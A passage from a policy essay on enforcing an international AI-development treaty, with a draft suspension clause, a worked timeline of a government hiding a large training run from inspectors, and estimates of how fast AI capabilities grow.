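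Sharing safety research probably wouldn't raise the overall danger, even though it makes cheating safer for the cheat and so more attractive. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if shared research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent, a government gains by cheating when its chance of winning is above 70 per cent, rather than 74 per cent, so slightly more governments would be tempted. But the risk in any race that followed would be halved, so sharing would raise the overall danger only if it more than doubled the chance of a race. That seems unlikely for such a small change in incentives.

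The reply I find hardest to dismiss, a sceptic might add, concerns the word "safety".

Many methods that make a model more obedient also make it more useful, because customers and armies want systems that follow instructions. Some test results are hazardous too. A report that a model can design a dangerous pathogen may show readers how to get the design, and a warning about an AI cyberattack may reveal an unpatched software flaw.

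The exemption should therefore be defined narrowly. It could cover incident warnings and findings that help a government recognise dangerous behaviour in a model, without details that would help an attacker. Training methods, staff exchanges and computing time for safety projects could then be suspended with the other benefits, so the violator would still be warned about dangerous models but would lose its part in the research on them.

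Even with these exemptions, a suspended state may prefer to leave and escape inspection. Under the superintelligence draft, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. If the other members could enforce this, the state would be much better off staying in as a suspended member, but they probably could not enforce it against a nuclear-armed state.

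### A worked clause

A clause based on these choices could read as follows. The deadlines for replies and access, and the 30-day limit, come from the superintelligence draft. In that draft, the 30-day limit applies instead when the head of the technical body tightens technical limits in an emergency before the Council has approved the change.

1. When the director-general receives credible evidence of an undeclared data centre or training run, he or she notifies the member the same day. The member acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains the evidence within five days.
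2. The council may order an inspection by a simple majority of votes cast. The member opens the site within 24 hours.
3. If the member misses a deadline or refuses access, the director-general stops its pooled compute, hosted models and chip deliveries the same day. They resume after 30 days unless the council has voted under paragraph 4.
4. After hearing the member, the council may continue these measures and suspend its voice rights, by two-thirds of votes cast.
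5. The accused member does not vote on its own case.
6. The member continues to pay its dues and admit inspectors. It continues to receive incident warnings, findings about dangerous behaviour, and medical and humanitarian services up to the previous year's level.
7. Its rights return 14 days after the director-general certifies that it has stopped the run, declared the data centre and placed the model's weights under seal, unless two-thirds of votes cast reject the certificate. For the next two years, inspectors may visit its data centres without a council vote.

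Suppose a member has hidden 5,000 H100 chips in an industrial building. The chips draw roughly 5 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts. The member is training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. If the chips spend half their time on useful calculation, the run takes 47 days. On day 14, an engineer sends the treaty body photographs and work schedules.

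| Day | Step | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The director-general receives the evidence and notifies the government | 30% |
| 2 | The government has acknowledged the notice | 34% |
| 5 | It explains that the building is a telephone exchange | 41% |
| 6 | The council orders an inspection | 43% |
| 7 | The government refuses access, and the director-general stops the shared services | 45% |
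| 21 | The council votes for full suspension | 75% |
| 33 | The run finishes | 100% |
| 60 | The government admits inspectors and seals the weights | |
| 90 | The director-general certifies that it has met the conditions | |
| 104 | Its rights return | |

The clause takes effect quickly but does not stop the training run, because the treaty body does not control the hidden chips. The run passed the legal limit on its fifth day, before anyone complained. The clause does give the government 26 days, between the first loss of benefits and the end of the run, to decide that the model is not worth the penalty. It also keeps the violator from using shared machines to adapt the model or offer it widely.

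If chips needed week-long licences to run, and the director-general refused to renew them on day 7, the machines would stop by day 14, with about 60 per cent of the run complete. Al Ramiah and colleagues think developers could add such licences to existing chips through software within a year, but that well-resourced governments might break them. A government planning to cheat would also look for chips that run without licences.

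How much these delays matter depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a research organisation, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it grows more than ninefold in the 286 days the OPCW took to suspend Syria, and by about 18 per cent in the 21 days the worked clause takes. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure. At that rate, growth would be nearly fivefold in 286 days and about 12 per cent in 21.

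These figures come from an industry without treaty limits, and a working agreement would presumably slow it down. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tests no longer reliably measure the strongest models. But a violator gains by making the progress that other members have given up, so it is reasonable to plan for the unrestricted pace.

The clause would also become less effective over time. The superintelligence draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a year later the same 5,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about 16 days. If the engineer again waited two weeks, the run would finish on day 2, before the government's explanation was due. Drafters could shorten the deadlines every year, but only down to the time that an honest government needs to answer. After that, detecting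 violations earlier would help more than suspending benefits faster.
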